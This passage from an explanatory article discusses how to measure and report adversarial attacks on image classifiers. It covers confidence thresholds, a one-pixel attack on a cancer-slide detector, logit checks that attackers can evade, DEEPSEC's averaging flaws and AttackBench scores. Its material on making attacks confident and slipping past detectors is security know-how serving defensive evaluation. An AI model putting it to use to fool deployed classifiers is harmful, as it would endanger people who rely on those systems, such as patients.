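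A defence can also lower the ordinary success rate while raising the success rate at a confidence threshold. Suppose it cuts S from 50% to 40%, but the share of attempts that succeed with confidence above 0.9 rises from 10% to 20%. An attacker facing a system with that threshold is now twice as successful. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports a pattern like this among adversarial training methods, several of which improved robust accuracy but became worse at giving their errors higher uncertainty than their correct answers. Grabinski and colleagues had found that adversarial training made confidence better at separating errors from correct answers. The findings are compatible because Grabinski and colleagues compared adversarial training with normal training, while Sournac and colleagues compared adversarial training methods with each other.

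### A contest that counted only confident mistakes

Brown and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, a public contest in which a defence would lose only by making a confident mistake. Models had to tell birds from bicycles and could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Their designers could choose any rule for abstaining. A confident mistake was an answer of "bird" when every human judge said "bicycle", or the reverse.

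Attackers faced no limit on perturbation size and could submit any image, including a new photograph, provided that the judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. They would also have full access to the model and its code. A single confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images. A defence could therefore reject up to a fifth of ordinary inputs, whereas Stutz and colleagues allowed it to reject 1% of correctly classified images.

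The contest required S(τ) to be exactly zero over every image an attacker could find. Neither average would help to judge a defence by this standard, because a defence that made one confident mistake in a million attempts would lose the contest, even though the mistake would hardly change A.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the open contest. They expected some defences to do well against those attacks and fail against others, which was one reason they wanted an open contest. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a network trained for the bird-or-bicycle task and shows attacked images that the network labelled correctly. Such examples are encouraging but can't establish that a network makes no confident mistakes.

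### Why a threshold can look safer than it is

A designer who sets a threshold using ordinary inputs learns how many of them the system will reject, but not how many attacked inputs will pass. A 1% rejection rate on clean images is compatible with any value of S(τ) from 0% to 100%.

Testing the threshold against attacks helps only if those attacks are designed to produce high confidence, and many stop at the decision boundary instead. When Carlini and Wagner's attack requires no margin, it stops near a tie, so few if any of its successes would pass a threshold of 0.9. With a required margin of 10 logits, its average confidence in Alkhouri and colleagues' comparison was 0.996, so by the lower limit given earlier, at least (0.996 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 96% of its successes would pass. It succeeded on 95.24% of images, so S(0.9) would be at least 91%. A designer who had tested only the version without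 a margin would have seen a low C and wrongly concluded that the system was almost immune.

### When extreme confidence gives an attack away

An attack can also push the logits so high that it becomes detectable. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) used unusually high logits to flag attacked images.

For each class, they collected the top logits of correctly classified training images and found the lower and upper quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. They flagged any image whose top logit exceeded

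Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁)

If the quartiles are 14 and 18 and k is 3, the limit is 18 + 3 × 4 = 30. At k = 3, the check wrongly flagged no more than 0.07% of genuine images on any of five networks. At k = 1.5, it wrongly flagged up to 1.7%. The smallest k that flagged no genuine images ranged from 2.2 to 4.9, depending on the network. These values were chosen using both the training and test images, so the check could still wrongly flag a few new images.

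To estimate how much the check would catch, the paper generated 500 attacked images for each class and took the highest logit that any of them reached. It then calculated the share of the range from zero to that logit that lay above the limit. The average was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on three ImageNet networks. These percentages are shares of a range of logits, not of attacks, although the paper treats them as approximate detection rates. If the limit is 30 and the highest logit is 300, the figure is 90%, even if nearly every attack stops at 25 and passes the check.

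An attack that stops at a target logit of 25 can still produce an extremely confident prediction. If the other 999 logits on an ImageNet network are 0, the target probability is above 0.9999999, so the example would pass both the rejection threshold and the logit check. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check can keep the logits within the normal range, and they recommend it only as a first line of defence that takes little computation. The check may be more useful against an attacker who needs a very large margin for an example to transfer, because the highest logits are the easiest to flag.

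### Scores that cross a threshold in a cancer-diagnosis network

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) tested how far changing one pixel could move the score of an IBM breast cancer detector. The detector examines 64 × 64 pixel pieces of microscope slides and scores each from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis, or cell division). The researchers used an evolutionary search like that of Su and colleagues, starting with clear cases, which were mitosis images that scored at least 0.9 and normal images that scored at most 0.1.

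In the attack that tried to make mitosis look normal, they report that 91% of attempts brought the score below 0.5 and 24% brought it below 0.05. These percentages leave out 1,594 attempts in which the search stopped after its first round, having moved the score by only 0.06 on average. The researchers themselves regard those attempts as failures. Including them gives:

| Final mitosis score | Number of attempts | Share of the 3,749 reported | Share of all 5,343 |
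|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 3,407 | 91% | 64% |
| Below 0.05 | 895 | 24% | 17% |

The exclusion also changes the average. The mean final score over the reported attempts was 0.20, so the mean probability of the target class, "normal", was 0.80. If the excluded images started with scores similar to the others', the average over all attempts was about 0.59.

With a single cut-off at 0.5, 64% of the attacked images pass as normal. If a hospital instead treated an image as normal only when its score was below 0.05, and sent anything between 0.05 and 0.95 to a pathologist, the attack's success rate would fall to 17% and the pathologist would see the other 47%. The pathologist would also see some unaltered mitosis images, since some of these scored as low as 0.90. A slide contains many small pieces, so a wrong score for one of them doesn't necessarily change the patient's diagnosis.

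Making normal tissue look like mitosis was much harder. Of 80,725 attempts, all but 205 stopped after the first round, with an average change of 0.001. Korpihalkola and colleagues write that 173 of the remaining 205 ended above 0.5, but the median final score in their table is 0.31, which is impossible if most scores were above 0.5. The 173 may be the number that stayed below 0.5, which would fit the table's mean of 0.36. None of the 205 passed 0.95, so in the hospital example the attack would never have produced an automatic finding of mitosis.

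## What should be reported to judge an attack's practical threat?

The success rate S and the full average A measure how a classifier responds to altered inputs. They don't measure what an attacker needs to make those inputs and get them to the classifier, or how much damage the wrong label does. Two attacks with the same S and A can therefore pose very different threats.

### What neither measure includes

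Many published attacks use the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't easily query either. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls some systems "invisible" because an ordinary user may never learn whether or why the system reacted.

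The classifier is also only one part of most systems. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that deep learning helps mostly in the last one. Suppose an attack fools the last layer 90% of the time, but the first three let through only 20% of the attacker's posts. If getting past the first three layers is independent of fooling the last, the attack succeeds 18% of the time.

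An attacker without access to gradients can send many inputs and observe the results. The attacks in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) need the system to return its confidence scores, while other attacks need only labels. Some queries can also carry a greater penalty than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) considers someone testing images against a filter for explicit content on X, which allows 2,400 posts a day. If X bans an account after ten violations, the attacker gets only about 20 posts, presumably because about half of them trigger the filter.

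The query limit alone can change a conclusion. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies a defence against people who copy a model by training another on its answers. Depending on the limit, the defence cut the copy's accuracy by as much as 40% or by only a few percent.

Query counts still don't measure the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues, who describe the contest, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human work. *SoK* likewise recommends considering running time when comparing success rates. More computation doesn't always help much, though. In *Evaluating the Robustness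 of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), trying more candidate changes at each step improved the attack only up to a point.

Apruzzese and colleagues found no recorded incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a company's detector was unsure about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few others they looked at closely used tricks that are decades old. But this sample was unlikely to include a high-confidence attack, because a page the detector confidently judged harmless would probably never have reached the analysts. The researchers leave open whether some real attackers use gradients.

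A perturbation budget is also a poor guide to what people notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under the standard measures. They also looked for real systems whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, doesn't need to hide the changes, because viewers will put up with odd cropping.

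Researchers can test directly whether people notice a change. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such tests, reports a cost of about £215 per study. It tested six attacks on 2,966 images each, and 39% of the attempts produced an adversarial example. Ratings of those examples cover only successful attempts, as does the success-only average C.

Some altered inputs work only inside a computer. Earlier experiments showed that printing can destroy a perturbation, and *SpacePhish* (2022) warns that an attack on a detector's numerical features may require an input that nobody could build. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks software that reads text from images, reports that even rounding and JPEG compression can erase the signal guiding its search.

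The harm depends on what the wrong label leads to. The OCR attack's objective rewards any change to the text, even scrambling a word that doesn't matter. Rewriting a chosen field, such as the amount on an invoice, could do far more damage, but the researchers found this much harder and didn't manage it in their pilot. Gilmer and colleagues compare subtly altering a stop sign with knocking it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars need to cope with missing signs anyway, which should also limit the harm from a misread one.

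If every success does the same damage, the expected damage is the number of attempts times the success rate S times the damage per success. The average target-class probability A matters here only if the damage depends on the model's confidence.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use similar reasoning to ask when a robust model is worth having. Suppose a fraction p of inputs are attacks, which always fool the normal model, and the robust model makes errors on attacked inputs only as often as on ordinary ones. If the normal model's accuracy is a, an ordinary error costs cₙ and an attack's error costs cₐ, the robust model can give up at most this much accuracy before it costs more than it saves:

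z = cₐpa / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

With a = 95%, p = 1% and equal costs, z is 0.95 percentage points. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much, z rises to about 48 points. The equation ignores training costs, which would lower both figures.

### Averages over attacks and averages over inputs

DEEPSEC, the platform that reused attacks built on undefended models, scored each defence by its average result against many attacks. Carlini objects that security requires a worst-case analysis, because a competent attacker uses whichever attack works best. A defence should therefore be judged by its result against the strongest attack.

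Suppose three attacks succeed against one defence 10%, 10% and 90% of the time, and against another 40% of the time each. The first defence has the lower average success rate (37% compared with 40%), but an attacker who knows which attack to use will beat it 90% of the time. Carlini found a real example in DEEPSEC's CIFAR-10 results. A defence called NAT had a better average than another form of adversarial training, although earlier attacks had left NAT less accurate under every measure of perturbation size.

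DEEPSEC also averaged over different kinds of budget. According to Carlini, its score of 60% robustness would mean that an attacker who picks a kind of budget at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L₂ 45% and L₀ 5%), and then picks one of the available attacks at random, fails 60% of the time. No attacker would choose budgets and attacks this way. Green and colleagues' average over budgets has a similar problem.

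If an attacker can try several attacks on each image, the success rate of even the strongest one can understate the risk. If three attacks each succeed on 40% of images, trying all three could succeed on anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on how much their successes overlap. An evaluator should therefore report the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds.

S, A and C average over inputs instead. This is reasonable when the attacker can't choose the input and the test images resemble the ones the attacker will have to use. Gilmer and colleagues note that the usual robustness figure is also an expectation over inputs, not a worst-case guarantee. A spammer, by contrast, can write a message from scratch and keep only versions that get through. For that attacker, an S of 5% may be enough, and the easiest inputs matter more than the average one.

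Averaging over attacks is appropriate when the mix of attacks is known. For example, a company could estimate last month's losses by averaging over the attacks it received, weighting each by its frequency. The same average would predict next month's losses only if the attackers didn't switch to the attacks that had worked best.

Researchers can also reasonably average one attack's results over repeated runs when the attacker would get only one, provided they report the spread. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's one-step attack 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If two attacks both vary that much, the difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

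Success rates must also be measured on the same inputs to be comparable. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for one attack and 16.3% for a stronger version of it, both against the same defence. The first rate was measured on the 134 images for which the attack had fooled the undefended model, and the second on all 1,000 images. The first attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the stronger version on about 163.

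### AttackBench and success across budgets

Plotting success rate against budget avoids relying on one arbitrary limit and can expose a broken attack. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a more powerful attacker does worse. Carlini found an example in DEEPSEC, where an MNIST attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, turned the whole curve into a score and used it to compare 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. The score, called optimality, works as follows:

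1. For each image, record the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeded.
2. Plot the model's accuracy against the budget and find the area under the curve. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area.
3. Build a best-case curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero.
4. Calculate the attack's optimality on this model, where ρ is the model's clean accuracy:

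   (ρε₀ − attack's area) / (ρε₀ − best-case area)

5. Average the result over the models.

With a clean accuracy of 0.9 and ε₀ = 4, the area under the accuracy curve is at most 3.6. If the area is 1.8 for the attack and 1.2 for the best case, the optimality is (3.6 − 1.8)/(3.6 − 1.2) = 75%. The numerator is the area between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the score compares how many correct labels the attack and the best case overturn, averaged over all budgets up to ε₀.

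These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Measure of size | Success with no limit on size | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with several targets | L∞ | 100% | 97.6% |
| One-step gradient sign | L∞ | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | L∞ | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| APGD, original code | L₁ | 100% | 90.9% |
| APGD, ART library | L₁ | 98.8% | 25.6% |

APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. All five rows have success rates above 97%, but their optimality ranges from 26% to 98%. The last two rows are the same attack in different software. The ART version restarts from five random points instead of one, so it ran out of queries before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD under L∞ scored 97% and 39.1%, and Cinà and colleagues noticed that they used different loss functions. Reporting only an attack's name and success rate therefore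 omits details that can affect its optimality, such as the number of restarts and the loss function.

None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which fits the earlier suspicion that large fixed steps weakened the view-invariant attack. No attack reached 100% optimality, so a thorough evaluation needs several attacks.

Optimality gives every budget up to ε₀ equal weight, so the higher-scoring of two attacks can be the weaker one at the budget a defender cares about. The best-case curve also includes only existing attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with full access to image models, so their ranking may not hold for attackers who can only send queries. Because the score is based on the smallest successful change, it doesn't measure the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

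### What quantiles, margins and rankings add

Researchers who don't know the reader's rejection threshold can report quantiles of the target-class probability instead of the success rate at that threshold. If the 75th percentile over all attempts is 0.96, a quarter of attempts reach at least 0.96. The quantiles should include failed attempts, because quantiles over successes alone have the same selection problem as C.

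Quantiles of the logit margin also show differences between attempts that are hard to see when their softmax probabilities are close to 1. The margin's distribution also gives the success rate S, which is the share of attempts with a positive margin, apart from ties. To interpret the margins, readers need the same model's margins on clean images.

Ranking measures describe how wrong the new label is. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a toy poodle. A one-step attack made the network label it "miniature poodle" with a probability of 0.566, while Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack made the network label it "snowmobile" with a probability of 0.005. By target-class probability, the first attack looks more than a hundred times as strong, even though its label is much closer to the correct one.

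Their first measure, adapted from the scoring of search results, ranks the attacks in the opposite order. It scores an attack by how highly the network had rated the new top label on the clean photograph. A score of 1 means no change, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. "Miniature poodle" had been the network's second-ranked label, so the one-step attack scores 0.977, while the snowmobile attack scores 0.

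Their second measure tracks the true class. If that class now has rank R and probability p, the score is

(1 + p) / (R + 1)

and it is 0 if the class has left the top five. After the one-step attack, "toy poodle" was second with a probability of 0.428, which gives 1.428/3 = 0.476. A class at rank R can't have a probability above 1/R, so the score lies between 1/(R + 1) and 1/R. Confidence can therefore never outweigh a better rank.

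The two ranking measures add the most information when every attack succeeds. Brama and colleagues compared five attacks using only successful examples, so accuracy was zero for all five, but both ranking measures separated them. When they compared defences, ordinary accuracy already separated them well. Neither ranking measure tracks harm directly. Confusing two kinds of shotgun may not matter in a scanner that detects guns, while in another system two neighbouring labels could lead to very different actions. The snowmobile example would also fail almost any rejection threshold.

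### A model results table

The documentation for HEART, a software library for testing models, recommends reporting how performance changes with the attacker's effort, starting from performance on clean inputs (HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*). It calls accuracy under attack "robust" when it is measured over all samples, and "adversarial" when it is measured only over samples the model labelled correctly before the attack. Other papers use these words differently, so it is safer to report the counts.

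The table below does this for an invented targeted attack on a ten-class image classifier.

| Entry | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and effort | Model's gradients; 200 passes and 3 seconds per image | Who could run the attack? |
| Target | Random choice from nine wrong labels | How hard was the task? |
| Budget | L∞, 8/255 | How much could the attacker change? |
| Stopping rule | 100 steps, no early stop; keeps the highest target-class probability | Was the attack trying to produce confidence? |
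| S | 60% (480 of 800 images first labelled correctly; 95% interval 57–63%) | How often does the model give the target label? |
| S at other budgets | 12% at 2/255, 34% at 4/255, 81% at 16/255 | Does the result depend on one limit? |
| S, any of three attacks | 66% (528 of 800) | Could a better attacker do more? |
| A, all 800 attempts | 0.55 | How much probability does the target get, failures included? |
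| C, 480 successes | 0.85 | How confident are the wrong labels? |
| Target-class probability, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of all attempts | 0.06, 0.70, 0.96, 0.99 | Are the attempts alike, or a mixture? |
| Success at a threshold of 0.9 | 34% (272 of 800) | How often would a cautious system act on the label? |
| Logit margin, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of all attempts | −2.7, 1.2, 3.6 | How far past the boundary do attempts end? |
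| Same 800 images before the attack | Mean confidence 0.93; median margin 4.0; mean target-class probability 0.01 | What is normal for this model? |
| S on a second model | 15% (108 of 720 images that both models first labelled correctly) | Does the attack transfer? |

A alone would guarantee only that S is at least 10%. At least three-quarters of the attempts end with a smaller margin than the model's median margin on clean images, even though C looks high. A different temperature would change A, C, the probability quantiles and the 34%, but not S.

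The table describes a digital attack, so the accompanying text should also state whether anyone tested the attack on people or through a camera, and how much harm each kind of wrong label would do. An attacker who can't see the model's gradients might have to build the examples on another model. For that attacker, the 15% in the last row is a better first estimate of success than the 60%.
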